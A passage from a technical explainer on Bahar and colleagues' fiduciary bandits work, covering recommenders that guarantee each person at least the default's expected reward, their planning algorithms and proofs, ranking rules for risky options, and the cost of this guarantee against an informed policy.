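  + Σ Pr(Xᵢ = c) · E[max(c, the highest reward in U without i)], over rewards c > R₁

W(U) is then the highest value of p(i) · Wᵢ(U) + p(r) · Wᵣ(U) over all permitted pairs, counting a single option as a pair with itself. If no pair is permitted, W(U) = R₁.

This calculation gives the table's figures for a default of 12. If the only untried option is option three or option four, the recommender is not allowed to try it, so the value is 12. If the only untried option is option two, the recommender tries it, and the value is 17.52.

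Suppose options two and three are both untried, and the recommender draws option two with probability 0.4 and option three with probability 0.6. If it draws option two, a poor result may leave it with only option three, which is worth 12, so the value of this draw is 17.65. If it draws option three, it can still try option two whatever the result, so the value is 18.36. The mix is worth 0.4 × 17.65 + 0.6 × 18.36 = 18.08.

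When all three options are untried, starting with options two and three is again worth 18.08, because option four adds nothing. Starting with options two and four is worth 0.7 × 17.65 + 0.3 × 18.08 = 17.77. A planner that looked only one step ahead would rank these two portfolios equally, since both have an expected reward of exactly 12.

With K options and a highest possible reward of H, there are at most 2^K sets of untried options and about H possible values of the default's reward, which gives at most about 2^K H states. Each state has about K² pairs to compare, and evaluating a pair means summing over up to H + 1 possible rewards. The running time is therefore O(2^K K² H²).

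For 20 options and rewards from 0 to 100, the product is 1,048,576 × 400 × 10,000, or about 4 × 10^12 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 70 minutes. Bahar and colleagues point out that the recommender can do this computation before anyone arrives. It could instead wait for the first person's reward. The floor never changes after that, so the recommender would need to plan for only one value of R₁ rather than a hundred, which would take less than a minute.

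Neither approach removes the factor 2^K. With 30 options the full calculation takes nearly four months at the same speed, and every further option more than doubles it. Measuring rewards more finely also adds steps. If a navigation service measured savings in seconds instead of minutes, H would be 60 times larger and the number of steps 3,600 times larger. Bahar and colleagues call the method efficient because they expect K to be fixed or much smaller than H and the number of people. That expectation is reasonable for a choice among half a dozen routes home, but not for a restaurant guide. The researchers' later method needs only about K log K steps when the poor-looking options can be ranked in a certain way.

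### Four options when the default gives 6

In the paper's example, the four options have true rewards of 6, 3, 7 and 2, which the recommender does not know. The first person takes the default and gets 6. Options two and three now look better than the default, and option four, with a prior mean of 5, looks slightly worse. Until an option beats 6, the recommender follows the plan below.

| Untried options | Next portfolio |
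|---|---|
| Two, three and four | Two with probability 0.1, four with 0.9 |
| Three and four | Three with probability 0.2, four with 0.8 |
| Two and three | Two alone |
| Three | Three alone |
| Four | None; everyone gets the default |

Bahar and colleagues describe one possible run of this plan. The second person draws option two, which had a probability of only 0.1, and gets 3. The third person draws option three from the 0.2 and 0.8 mix and gets 7. That beats the default, so the second phase begins.

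Option four is still untried. It could give as much as 10, so the recommender cannot skip it, but its prior mean is below 6, so the recommender cannot recommend it outright. The mixing probability is (7 − 6) / (7 − 5) = 0.5. From the fourth person on, each person gets option three or option four with equal probability, until someone gets option four and a reward of 2. Everyone after that gets option three and a reward of 7.

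With these true rewards, the path in the paper has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. In 90% of cases, the second person draws option four and gets 2. The third person then takes option two and gets 3, and the fourth takes option three and gets 7. In the remaining 8%, the second person draws option two, the third draws option four and the fourth takes option three. All three paths end with everyone getting 7.

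On the most likely path, the second and third people get rewards of 2 and 3, when the default would have given each of them 6. Neither result breaks the EAIR guarantee, because the second person's portfolio had an expected reward of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 and the third person's recommendation had an expected reward of 15. The second person had a 90% chance of drawing an option that looked worse than the default, compared with 40% in the three roads example, but option four's expected reward is only 1 below the default's, instead of 3.

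The plan can also fail to try everything. If options two and three come up before option four and neither gives more than 6, the recommender may never try option four. The probability of this, averaged over all possible rewards of the three options, is

0.1 × 7/31 × 0.2 × 7/21 ≈ 0.0015

or about 1 in 660. When it happens, later people lose 0.91 each on average compared with an informed policy, so the expected loss per person is about 0.0014, out of an average of 17.6. Starting with options three and four would do equally well.

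A less careful recommender would give the second person option two alone and start mixing options only with the third person. That makes the dead end ten times as likely, at about 1 in 66, and lowers later people's rewards by roughly 0.012 each on average, but it raises the second person's expected reward from 6 to 15. Hundreds of people would have to use the service before the careful plan produced a higher total reward, and its advantage after that would be too small for any of them to notice. The case for planning is much stronger with the default at 12, because mixing options two and three lowers the second person's expected reward from 15 to 12 and raises the long-run average by 0.43.

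The second phase has a similar weakness when few people are left. On the paper's path, the recommender could stop after the third person and give everyone 7. Trying option four takes two people on average, each with an expected reward of 6 instead of 7, so the expected loss is about 2 in total. Option four beats 7 in 3 of its 11 cases, and the average gain over all 11 is 6/11, or about 0.55, for each later person. The trial therefore raises the expected total reward only if about four or more people arrive after it. Fiduciary Explore and Exploit makes the trial regardless. Bahar and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that such trials may not be worthwhile near the end, and leave the question of when to stop to future work.

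## Why the algorithm keeps its promise and is nearly the best that can

*Fiduciary Bandits* proves that Fiduciary Explore and Exploit never offers anyone a portfolio worth less than the default, and that no other recommender with this guarantee can do much better on average once enough people have arrived. The arguments are short, though two steps in the printed proofs need repair.

W* is the value of the best plan before anyone arrives, averaged over the rewards the default might give. On the three roads, W* is about 17.27 minutes per driver, compared with 15 for a recommender that always suggests the default.

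### Every portfolio reaches the floor

EAIR has to hold after every possible history, and every history belongs to one of the algorithm's three phases.

In the first phase, the first person gets the default, so they do no worse than the default. For everyone after that, the planner may use only portfolios of untried options that satisfy Σ p(i) · μᵢ ≥ R₁. An untried option's expected reward is still its prior mean, so this condition is the EAIR inequality.

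In the second phase, the recommender has an option with a reward M above R₁ and wants to try option i. If μᵢ is at least R₁, it recommends option i outright and the inequality holds. Otherwise it draws option i with probability q = (M − R₁) / (M − μᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1 because μᵢ < R₁ < M. The portfolio's expected reward is

q · μᵢ + (1 − q) · M = M − q · (M − μᵢ) = M − (M − R₁) = R₁

The lottery meets the floor with nothing to spare, and the calculation is the same for each person who faces it.

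In the third phase, everyone gets the best reward found so far. This is at least R₁, because the first person tried the default.

### Why no EAIR recommender can beat the plan

The planner is restricted to portfolios of untried options and counts only the reward at the end. To rule out that another recommender could gain from moves the planner excludes, Bahar and colleagues start with an arbitrary EAIR recommender and change it twice, without lowering its total reward either time, so that they can compare it with a plan.

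The first change removes pointless recommendations. When the recommender would suggest an option that somebody has already tried and that gave no more than the default, the modified version suggests the default instead. The person gets at least as much as before, so the portfolio's expected reward cannot fall and EAIR still holds.

The original recommender's later choices may depend on its earlier recommendations, so the modified version keeps a fictitious history alongside the real one. In the fictitious history, it records the option the original would have recommended and the reward that option gave last time, and it bases its next choice on this record. Nobody has to try the option again, because rewards are static and the result would be the same.

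The second change adds an oracle that reveals the best of all K options as soon as someone finds one better than the default. Everyone after that gets the best option, so again the total reward does not fall.

This version may break EAIR. Suppose the default saves 8 minutes, the second road saves 9, and the third, which nobody has tried, would save 10. The oracle sends the next driver down the third road, but given the history, that road's expected saving is only 5 minutes, which is below the floor.

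The breach doesn't invalidate the proof, because nobody has to run the oracle version. It only has to do at least as well as the original recommender, so if it cannot beat W*, the original cannot either. The oracle appears only after the recommender has found something better than the default by permitted means. If it were available from the start, the comparison would be with the informed policy, and the bound would be too high. Once an option has beaten the default, Fiduciary Explore and Exploit can learn through its lotteries whatever the oracle would have revealed, so the oracle saves time but does not raise the long-run reward.

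The last step turns the modified recommender into a plan. Until the oracle appears, its portfolios contain only untried options and the default. The original planning problem leaves out the default after the first round, so the proof has to show that including it would not help. If a portfolio puts probability d on the default, with d below 1, EAIR requires

d · R₁ + Σ p(i) · μᵢ ≥ R₁, and therefore Σ p(i) · μᵢ ≥ (1 − d) · R₁

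Dividing by 1 − d gives a portfolio of untried options that meets the floor without the default, so removing the default only shortens the wait. A recommender that suggests only the default gives everyone R₁, and no plan ends with less than R₁.

A person who tries a new option before the oracle appears gets either no more than R₁ or the reward that triggers the oracle, which cannot exceed the best option's reward, so nobody gets more than the reward at the end of the corresponding plan. The expected value of that final reward is at most W*, however many people arrive.

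The printed proof needs two corrections. In the planning problem that includes the default, it values the default at its prior mean instead of the reward already observed. Suppose the default's prior mean is 15 minutes saved, but it actually saved 8. A portfolio with 30% on the default and 70% on the third road would seem to be worth 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8 minutes, but under EAIR it is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. Replacing the prior mean with R₁, as in the inequality above, fixes this.

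The theorem also requires the default to have strictly the highest prior mean, while the paper's basic model allows ties. Take two roads that are each equally likely to save any whole number of minutes from 0 to 20. Because both have a mean of 10, an EAIR recommender may try the other road first and then the default. It always learns both rewards, so later drivers save 13.49 minutes on average. A plan that must start with the default cannot try the other road if the default saves more than 10 minutes, so later drivers save only 13.12 minutes on average. Bahar and colleagues do assume a strictly best default later in the paper, when they consider people who can refuse a recommendation.

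### What exploration costs

An upper limit is useful only if some recommender comes close to it. In the third phase of Fiduciary Explore and Exploit, people get the reward at the end of the best plan, which averages W*. The remaining loss comes from people who arrive earlier.

Everyone in the first phase tries something new, so that phase involves at most K people. In the second phase, the chance of trying option i is (M − R₁) / (M − μᵢ). Rewards are whole numbers from 0 to H, so M exceeds R₁ by at least 1, and M − μᵢ is at most H. The chance is therefore at least 1/H, so it takes at most H people on average to get one option tried. Fewer than K options are left, so the second phase involves at most KH people on average. Together, the two phases involve at most K + KH = K(H + 1) people on average.

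None of them can lose more than H compared with the reward at the end of the plan. For n people, this gives

expected total loss ≤ KH(H + 1)

average gap ≤ KH(H + 1) / n = O(KH²/n)

The printed proof instead multiplies the expected length of exploration by the default's prior mean. This treats the length as independent of what the default gave, but on the three roads a second driver explores only if the default saved 10 minutes or less.

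The proof's final bound on the total loss, K(H + 1) · (W* − μ₁), is still correct. Whatever the rewards are, the expected number of explorers is at most K(H + 1), and EAIR gives each of them at least R₁ in expectation. Their average shortfall can therefore be measured from R₁ for each possible set of rewards, then averaged over all the sets. The cruder bound of H per person does not need this argument.

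Both bounds are very loose. With K = 3 and H = 30, the direct bound on total loss is 2,790 minutes, but working through all the cases for the three roads gives an expected loss of about 3.4 minutes if the recommender tries the second road before the third whenever the plan permits either order. Exploration usually ends with the first driver. Lotteries in the second phase are rare, and even the least favorable one succeeds with probability 1/4, not 1/30. The direct bound requires 27,900 drivers to guarantee an average within 0.1 minutes of W*, but 34 are enough.

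A single run can last longer than the average, but Bahar and colleagues also show that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the second phase ends within max{2KH, 2H² ln(1/ε)} people. For the three roads and a probability of 99%, this bound is about 8,300 drivers, again far more than the example needs.

### A bounded loss or a vanishing one

Bahar and colleagues call a recommender *asymptotically optimal* if its average reward falls short of the best possible by o(1/n). This means that the total loss over all n people, which is n times the gap, must go to zero as n grows. They prove a gap of O(1/n), which means only that the total loss stays below a fixed number. The ICML version of the paper has the same mismatch between definition and result.

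They also describe their definition as equivalent to sublinear regret, but sublinear regret is a weaker requirement because it lets the total loss grow as long as it grows more slowly than n. The result they prove is stronger than sublinear regret but weaker than their formal definition.

The algorithm does not always meet the formal definition. If the default saves 5 minutes or less, the recommender may try the other two roads in either order, and the planner ranks both orders equally because they lead to the same final reward. But if the second road is tried first and saves at least 10 minutes, nobody has to try the third. Starting with the third road loses about 5.2 more minutes in total on average. This difference does not shrink as more drivers follow, though it hardly matters among a million of them.

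### What the proofs assume

Static rewards matter at almost every step. Because rewards are static, M is certain in the second phase, one trial is enough to learn an option's value, and the modified recommender can fill in its fictitious history.

The limit on the length of exploration also depends on rewards taking finitely many values, which ensures that any option better than the default is better by at least some minimum amount. Suppose savings could be any number of minutes, the default saves 8, and the second road saves 8.01. The recommender can then draw the third road with probability only 0.01/3.01, so it takes 301 drivers on average before one tries it. With whole minutes, the average is never more than four.

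In their 2025 paper, Bahar and colleagues give a bound that also covers continuous rewards. With the default at zero, δ is the highest positive reward among the options that looked better than the default, and η is the largest expected shortfall among the others. Each lottery succeeds with probability at least δ/(δ + η), so exploration takes at most K(1 + η · E[1/δ]) lotteries in expectation. But E[1/δ] can be infinite, and then the bound gives no limit. This happens, for example, with truncated normal distributions, which the paper lists among its natural cases, if they have positive density just above zero. The average gap still goes to zero, but the total loss may grow, at most roughly in proportion to log n.

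The algorithm's planning relies on independent rewards more than its promise does. If a jam on one road makes a jam on the next more likely, a recommender that accounts for this can update both roads' expected rewards and still check every portfolio against the floor. But it can no longer plan using only the untried options, R₁ and M, because the rewards of failed options now help predict those of untried ones. A recommender that wrongly treats rewards as independent will use the wrong expected rewards and may break the promise.

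Wrong priors have the same effect. Suppose the default saves 8 minutes and the recommender believes that the third road saves 5 on average. Roadworks have in fact reduced its savings to between 0 and 4 minutes, with a mean of 2. The recommender offers the second driver the usual lottery, with 60% on the second road and 40% on the third. By its own calculation this is worth 8 minutes, but the true value is

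0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

If the second road comes up and saves 9 minutes, the recommender moves to a lottery with 75% on the second road and 25% on the third. The true value of this lottery is 7.25, and on average four drivers face it before one of them takes the third road. Because the algorithm uses the entire surplus over the default, overestimating an untried option in these lotteries puts the portfolio's value below the floor by the error times that option's probability. The recommender is unlikely to notice, because when a driver tries the third road and saves 3 minutes, that result is unremarkable under the old prior too.

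The first person and everyone in the third phase are safe from this error, because their guarantee does not depend on the prior mean of any untried option. Underestimating an option does not break the promise either, but it may prevent a useful trial.

A cautious recommender that knew each prior mean to within 1 minute could leave a margin by planning as if the second and third roads saved 9 and 4 minutes on average instead of 10 and 5. With the default at 8, the largest permitted probability for the third road would fall from 40% to 20%. If the original priors were right, the long-run average would fall only from 11.765 to 11.742. But with the default at 10, the recommender could no longer try the second road, and the average would fall from 12.62 to 10.

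Bahar and colleagues (2020) contrast their guarantee with methods that learn which choices are safe as they go and can promise safety only with high probability. Their guarantee holds in every round because they assume knowledge that is "perfect in the Bayesian sense". A service that estimates its priors from past trips lacks this knowledge, so its guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates.

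*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) shows that the designer can make following the advice an approximate equilibrium without knowing the prior. Doing without the prior is harder for EAIR. A recommender that knew only that each road saves between 0 and 30 minutes could not show that any untried road reaches the floor, so it would have to recommend the default to everyone unless the default had saved nothing.

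## Faster planning when the risky options can be ranked

The dynamic programming in *Fiduciary Bandits* takes months with 30 options. In 2025, Bahar and colleagues showed that a sort can replace it if the options that look worse than the default can be ranked in a certain way. Sorting K options takes on the order of K log K steps, or about 150 for 30 options.

Bahar and colleagues first published the rule in 2020 as a result about safe learning, with a "safe arm" as the default. The 2025 paper recasts it as a way of advising people, corrects the bound on how long exploration takes, and adds a version for principals who can refuse. The paper appeared at that year's International Symposium on Algorithmic Game Theory under a new title, *Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors*.

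### Good options, poor options and a ranking

Both papers fix the default's reward at 0 and measure every other reward relative to it. For the three roads, we subtract the default's reward, R₁, from each road's reward once the first driver has revealed it. If the default saves 8 minutes, the second road's prior mean becomes +2 and the third's −3.

An option is *good* here if its prior mean is positive and *poor* if the mean is negative. The labels describe only the priors, so a good option can still turn out worse than the default. EAIR now requires every portfolio to have an expected reward of at least 0.

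The ranking is called *stochastic order*. A reward X dominates a reward Y if

Pr(X ≥ x) ≥ Pr(Y ≥ x) for every number x

The algorithm requires that, of any two poor options, one is at least as likely as the other to reach every possible target. It places no such condition on the good options.

Normal distributions with the same variance satisfy this condition, since one is just the other shifted along. So do the roads, where savings of 0 to 20 minutes dominate savings of 0 to 10. A higher mean alone does not guarantee dominance. For example, if one normally distributed option has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean −2 and standard deviation 3, neither dominates the other. The first has the higher mean, but the second has a 9% chance of giving more than 2, against about 0.1% for the first.

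### The rule

While untried options of both kinds remain, the recommender takes any untried good option i and the untried poor option j with the highest prior mean. It mixes them with the two-option weights from *Fiduciary Bandits*, which make the portfolio's expected reward 0 and give option j a probability of μᵢ / (μᵢ + |μⱼ|). If only good options remain, the recommender tries them one at a time. If only poor ones remain, this part of the plan ends.

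In the papers' example, four options have normal rewards with variance 1 and means 2, 1, −1 and −2. Option three is the better of the two poor options, so the rule starts by pairing it with option one or option two. If the rule chooses option one, the weights are 1/3 on option one and 2/3 on option three. If option three comes up, the next pair could be options one and four, with equal weights. If option one comes up instead, the next pair is options two and three, also with equal weights.

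In the 2025 version, the choice of the next pair depends only on which options are untried, so the recommender ignores the rewards until no pair is left. If no option has given more than 0 by then, everyone after that gets the default. Otherwise, the recommender tries the remaining poor options with the repeated lotteries from the second phase of Fiduciary Explore and Exploit. Each draw is a *Bernoulli trial*, a random event that either succeeds or fails. If the best reward so far is 1.5, a trial succeeds with probability 0.6 for option three and 0.43 for option four, so a success takes 1.7 and 2.3 people on average, respectively.

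The 2020 version switches earlier. As soon as any option beats the default, it tries the remaining good options outright and then starts the Bernoulli trials. The long-run average is the same. Total reward during exploration is nearly the same, because somebody has to try each option once in either version. The versions differ in who gets the low rewards. A person who gets a mix of two untried options has an expected reward of 0, while a person who gets an untried good option alone can expect 1 or 2.

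Like Fiduciary Explore and Exploit, both versions make these trials whether or not they are worthwhile. Normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, so the recommender can never rule an option out completely. Suppose option one gives 4 and option four is still untried. Option four has about a one in a billion chance of giving more than 4, which is six standard deviations above its mean. The recommender tries it anyway, and the person who receives it loses 6 in expectation. About 38 billion more people would have to arrive before the expected gain covered that loss.

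### Why every pairing has the same chance of reaching everything

The proof that the rule is optimal relies on the Equivalence Lemma, a result Bahar and colleagues call "rather surprising". It applies to any plan that always mixes a good option with a poor one at an expected reward of 0 while both kinds remain. The probability that such a plan tries every option, before any Bernoulli trials, does not depend on which pairs it uses.

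In the four-option example, the probability is 1/2, and the table shows why for each possible first pair. The middle columns give the chance of reaching everything after the first draw, which is the same however the plan continues.

| First pair | If the good option comes up | If the poor option comes up | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and three | 1/6 (probability 1/3) | 2/3 (probability 2/3) | 1/2 |
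| One and four | 1/6 (probability 1/2) | 5/6 (probability 1/2) | 1/2 |
| Two and three | 1/3 (probability 1/2) | 2/3 (probability 1/2) | 1/2 |
| Two and four | 1/3 (probability 2/3) | 5/6 (probability 1/3) | 1/2 |

For example, pairing options two and four is unlikely to use up option four. If it does, the recommender still has options one and two, and only the easier poor option is left to reach. The advantages and disadvantages cancel exactly.

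The published proof is a long induction on the numbers of good and poor options. Its simplest case has one good option and several poor ones. The plan reaches everything only if each poor option comes up before the good one does, which has probability

μ₁/(μ₁ + |μ₂|) × μ₁/(μ₁ + |μ₃|) × …

where option 1 is the good one. A product is the same in any order, so the order of the poor options makes no difference. (The printed formula has the wrong numerators here and in the matching case with one poor option, but the argument about the order still works.)

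A shorter argument covers all cases at once. Each option has a clock that runs for a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean is the option's distance from the default. When the plan pairs two options, both clocks start, and the option whose clock runs out first is drawn. If the clocks run for 2 minutes and 1 minute on average, the 1-minute clock runs out first with probability 2/3, which is the weight the portfolio puts on option three when it is paired with option one. The probabilities also match the portfolio's weights for every other pair.

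The survivor's clock then stops until the plan uses that option again. Because the clock's time is exponential, the time left on it has the same distribution as at the start, however long it has already run. The next pair's weights are therefore also correct.

At every moment, one good option's clock and one poor option's clock are running, so the two sides use up time equally fast. The plan reaches every poor option if the poor options' clocks have less total time than the good options' clocks. The pairing doesn't change either total. In the example, each side has one clock with a mean of 2 and one with a mean of 1, so the two sides are equally likely to run out first, and the plan reaches every poor option with probability 1/2.

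The rule can use *any* good option because it doesn't matter which one supplies time first. If the order of the poor options is fixed, the total time on the good options' clocks determines how far down the list the plan gets.

A recommender that tries both good options alone before anything else is not covered by the lemma, because it doesn't mix while it can.

### Which poor option should go first

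Given the lemma, the planner can influence only which poor options stay untried. In the example, the plan reaches every option half the time, and otherwise the order of the poor options determines which of them are left untried.

| Plan | Everything tried | One poor option left | Both poor options left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option three before option four | 1/2 | 1/3 (option four) | 1/6 |
| Option four before option three | 1/2 | 1/6 (option three) | 1/3 |
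| Both good options alone first | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving an option untried harms later people only if every option tried so far gave 0 or less, since otherwise Bernoulli trials will reveal it. The worst ending is then to miss both poor options. Missing only option four does less harm than missing only option three, for two reasons that follow from stochastic order. Option three is more likely than option four to be above 0, so trying it is more likely to make Bernoulli trials possible. It also has the larger expected gain above 0, so missing it loses more.

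Starting with the better poor option therefore helps in two ways. It leaves both untried less often, because an option closer to the default gets a higher weight in the mix. And when only one goes untried, it is the less valuable one. The lemma fixes the total probability of leaving at least one untried, so nothing offsets these gains and the better option should go first.

With more options, Bahar and colleagues extend the result by induction. They point out that one shortcut fails because the recommender is not always in a better position after trying the better poor option. Suppose the four means in the example stay the same but every reward is either +5 or −5, so that the probabilities of +5 are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. These rewards are also stochastically ordered. The long-run average under the best continuation is 4.720 if the first person draws option four, but 4.712 if they draw option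 three, because the harder of the two poor options still has to be tried.

But the recommender cannot simply choose which poor option comes up. In a mix with option one, option three comes up with probability 2/3 and option four with probability 1/2. If option one comes up instead, the average falls to 4.538. The two first pairs are therefore worth

2/3 × 4.712 + 1/3 × 4.538 ≈ 4.654 for options one and three

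1/2 × 4.720 + 1/2 × 4.538 ≈ 4.629 for options one and four

The higher chance of success more than makes up for the slightly worse position afterward.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the priors. With ±5 rewards, the simplest plan, which tries both good options alone first, has a long-run average of 4.40, because 12% of the time both options fail and the recommender can then use only the default. Putting option four before option three throughout gives 4.604, the rule gives 4.654, and an informed policy would get 4.748. The rule closes about 73% of the gap between the simplest plan and the informed policy.

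With the papers' normal rewards, the possible gain is small enough that a service could ignore the problem. Options one and two both turn out worse than the default only 0.36% of the time, and even then the poor options rarely offer much. An informed policy averages about 2.2. In the long run, trying both good options first falls short of that by about 0.0003 per person, and the rule falls short by about 0.00006.

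The rule also agrees with the dynamic programming results for the four options in *Fiduciary Bandits*. When the default is 12, the rule pairs options two and three with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which is also the best portfolio under dynamic programming. When the default is 6, the rule can pair either good option with option four, and dynamic programming also showed no difference between the two.

### How soon the average gets close

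The rule maximizes the long-run average, which Bahar and colleagues write as OPT∞. To say how soon a recommender gets there, they assume that rewards are bounded and show that, for large enough T, the average over T people is at least

(1 − K(1 + η · E[1/δ]) / T) · OPT∞

As before, δ is the highest positive reward among the good options, and η is the largest expected shortfall among the poor ones. In the ±5 example, δ is 5, η is 2 and K is 4, so the subtracted term is 5.6/T. With a thousand people, the average is within about 0.6% of the best possible.

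The 2020 version has a similar bound but uses the actual rewards instead of an expectation, so nobody could calculate it before the exploration was over. It also defines δ as the larger of the highest positive reward among the good options and the lowest positive reward among the poor ones, which can overstate how fast the trials go. Suppose the best good option gave 0.1, and option three, still untried, would give 5. The 2020 bound is calculated as if the recommender already had a reward of 5 to mix with, which would give option three an 83% chance of coming up. The recommender has only 0.1, so the chance is 9%. The 2025 definition removes this error by using only the good options, all of which the recommender has tried by the time the Bernoulli trials begin.

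The papers' example is one of the continuous cases in which E[1/δ] is infinite, so the 2025 bound is uninformative. The example also falls outside the theorem because its normally distributed rewards are unbounded. Cutting off the extreme values would fix that but leave E[1/δ] infinite.

This matters much less in practice than an infinite expectation suggests, because the long waits come only from rewards very close to zero. In the example, the chance that the best good reward is between 0 and a small ε is only about 0.014ε. A reward of 0.001 would require thousands of Bernoulli trials, but a reward that small or smaller occurs in only about one in 70,000 runs. Each tenfold increase in the number of people adds only about 0.1 to the expected number of trials from these cases. The expectation has no upper limit, but even with a billion people these cases add less than one trial on average.

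When rewards can take only two values, one above the default and one below, the recommender can skip the Bernoulli trials. Once somebody gets the higher value, no other option can beat it. The 2025 paper states that in this case the recommender's average equals OPT∞ after a finite number of people. That cannot be right in the ±5 example. The first person can expect at most 2 and each later person at most 4.654, so the average always stays below 4.654. The 2020 paper more carefully compares the recommender's average with the best possible result for the same number of people.

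### When a long shot breaks the ranking

Assuming stochastic order excludes cases where one option looks worse on average than another but might turn out much better. This is a serious restriction, because such options are often the reason to explore. For example, a new restaurant with an ambitious menu may disappoint most diners but still have a better chance than a dull one of becoming the best in town.

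Bahar and colleagues identify three properties of a poor option that matter. Its mean determines how often the recommender can draw it. Its chance of beating the default determines how likely it is to make Bernoulli trials possible. The rewards that would follow such a success determine how much is lost by missing it. Under stochastic order, all three rank the poor options the same way. Without it, the rankings can conflict, and the rule may choose badly because it uses only the mean.

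A small case shows the conflict:

- a good option that gives 10 or −6 with equal probability, for a mean of 2
- a modest option that gives 1 with probability 0.2 and −1.5 otherwise, for a mean of −1
- a long shot that gives 10 with probability 0.2 and −5 otherwise, for a mean of −2

The rule starts with the modest option because its mean is higher, which gives a long-run average of 5.453. Starting with the long shot gives 5.527, even though the long shot succeeds only half the time, compared with two-thirds for the modest option. Both plans get to try every option with probability 1/3, as the lemma implies, since it does not depend on stochastic order. The rule does worse because it more often ends with the long shot untried, and the modest option's reward of 1 is too small to make up for that.

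For the general case, Bahar and colleagues conjecture that the recommender should choose the poor option with the highest value of

f(j) = Pr(Xⱼ > 0) · E[highest reward in U | Xⱼ > 0] / |μⱼ|

where U is the set of all untried options, good and poor. A number like this, which ranks options so that the planner can simply take the highest, is called an *index*. This one combines the three considerations. It rises with the chance of beating the default and with the rewards that would follow, and it falls as the option's mean gets further below zero. The researchers say that the small cases they solved while proving their main theorem support it.

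The same three options show that the conjecture is false as printed. The index is 0.2 × 6.4 / 1 = 1.28 for the modest option and 0.2 × 10 / 2 = 1 for the long shot, so ordering by the index also starts with the modest option. This happens because U includes the good option, whose possible reward of 10 makes a success with the modest option look valuable. But the recommender misses a poor option only after it has tried all the good ones and they have failed, and then the good option's 10 is not available.

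The natural repair is to take the highest reward among the untried *poor* options only. The index then becomes 0.56 for the modest option and 1 for the long shot, which is the right way round. With one good option and two poor ones, this version always picks the better order. To see why, write h(j) for the index's numerator. Comparing the expected losses of the two orders shows that starting with option j is better exactly when

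h(j) / |μⱼ| > h(k) / |μₖ|

where k is the other poor option. This does not settle what happens with three or more poor options, because removing one of them changes the index of the others.

The 2025 paper compares its rule with Martin Weitzman's solution, from the late 1970s, to a problem known as Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a known cost of opening it, and can keep only the best prize found. Weitzman gave each box an index z, which solves

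E[max(X − z, 0)] = cost of opening the box

The searcher should open the box with the highest index first and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the index of every unopened box. Suppose two boxes each cost 1 to open. The first contains a prize of 10 with probability 0.2, the second contains a prize of 4 with probability 0.5, and each is otherwise empty. Both have an average prize of 2, but the index is 5 for the first box and 2 for the second. The riskier box goes first because the searcher can ignore a bad prize and keep a good one.

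The recommender can also ignore bad results once it has seen them, but it can try a poor option only by mixing it with a better one, whereas Weitzman's searcher can open any box at any time by paying the cost. A poor option's distance below the default therefore acts somewhat like that cost, and the good options have to offset it. Weitzman's index for a box depends on that box alone, so the searcher can calculate all the indices once and sort them. The recommender can do the same with prior means when stochastic order holds. Under the conjectured index, even after the repair, it would have to recalculate after every trial of a poor option.

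## Measured against a policy that knows every option

An EAIR recommender can give every driver at least the default's expected reward, but in general it cannot match an informed policy, however many drivers it serves. On the three roads it falls short by only about 0.26 minutes per driver in the long run, but in the worst examples the informed policy does many times better.

### A floor, a difference and a ratio

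A recommender can be judged in three ways: by the EAIR floor, by its regret against the informed policy, and by a welfare ratio. The ratio is the informed policy's long-run average divided by the recommender's, so a ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal.

Neither meeting the floor nor having small regret guarantees the other. A recommender that always suggests the default meets the floor in every round, but on the three roads its regret grows by about 2.5 minutes with each driver. Full exploration has bounded regret and a ratio of 1, but it violates the floor when it sends the second driver down a second road that looks worse than the default.

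Regret and the ratio are more closely related. If regret grows more slowly than the number of people, the loss per person shrinks to zero, and the long-run ratio is 1 as long as the best option has positive value. But regret can keep growing when the ratio is merely close to 1. On the three roads, the informed policy averages 17.535 minutes and the best EAIR recommender 17.273. The ratio is 1.015, but a million drivers together lose about 261,000 minutes. The ratio can also be large when the loss per person is small. If an informed policy averages 0.02 and the recommender 0.01, the ratio is 2, although the average loss per person is only 0.01.

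### A loss that never stops

With static rewards and no floor, total regret is at most KH. Full exploration takes K trials, each of which gives at most H less than the best option, and everyone after that gets the best option. For the three roads, this limit is 90 minutes, well above the expected loss of 22.6 minutes.

No such limit holds under EAIR. Suppose the default road saves 11 minutes, while the second saves 10 on average and the third 5. Every portfolio that includes the second or third road then saves less than 11 minutes on average, so the recommender must suggest the default to everyone.

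The informed policy takes the second road whenever it saves more than 11 minutes. (The third road never saves more than 10.) Its average is

(12 × 11 + 12 + 13 + … + 20) / 21 = 276 / 21 ≈ 13.143

The EAIR recommender therefore loses 2.143 minutes per driver, or about 2,143 minutes over 1,000 drivers. A recommender without the floor would send the second driver down the second road and then settle on the better of the two. Compared with the informed policy, the first driver would lose 2.143 minutes, the second 3.143, and later drivers nothing. The total loss would be about 5.3 minutes, however many drivers follow.

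The figure of 2.143 is an average over 21 equally likely cases. In 12 of them, the second road saves 11 minutes or less, and the drivers lose nothing by staying on the default. In the other 9, every driver loses between 1 and 9 minutes, or 5 on average. The recommender cannot learn which case it is in from more trips down the default road.

This protects the second driver from an expected loss of one minute, since the second road is expected to save 10 minutes and the default saves 11. Each driver from the third on loses more than two minutes because of this protection.

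Averaged over the possible savings from the default, the long-run loss is about 0.26 minutes per driver. About 97% of this loss comes from cases like this one, in which the default saves between 11 and 19 minutes and the recommender cannot explore at all. The rest, which is the only part that better planning can reduce, comes from cases in which the second road saves less than hoped and the recommender cannot then try the third.

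This is consistent with the optimality result for Fiduciary Explore and Exploit, which compares the algorithm with the best EAIR recommender rather than an informed policy. The loss also depends on applying the floor in every round. Wu and colleagues instead apply it to a running total.

### When the floor costs nothing

The floor does not always reduce long-run welfare. Suppose that rewards are whole numbers, that the default has the highest prior mean, and that it has just given R₁. The recommender can still do as well as an informed policy in the long run if either of these conditions holds:

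- every option that could beat R₁ has a prior mean of at least R₁
- some option is certain to beat R₁

Under the first condition, the recommender can try every relevant option directly. Under the second, it can start with the option that is certain to beat the default and then use lotteries to try all the others.

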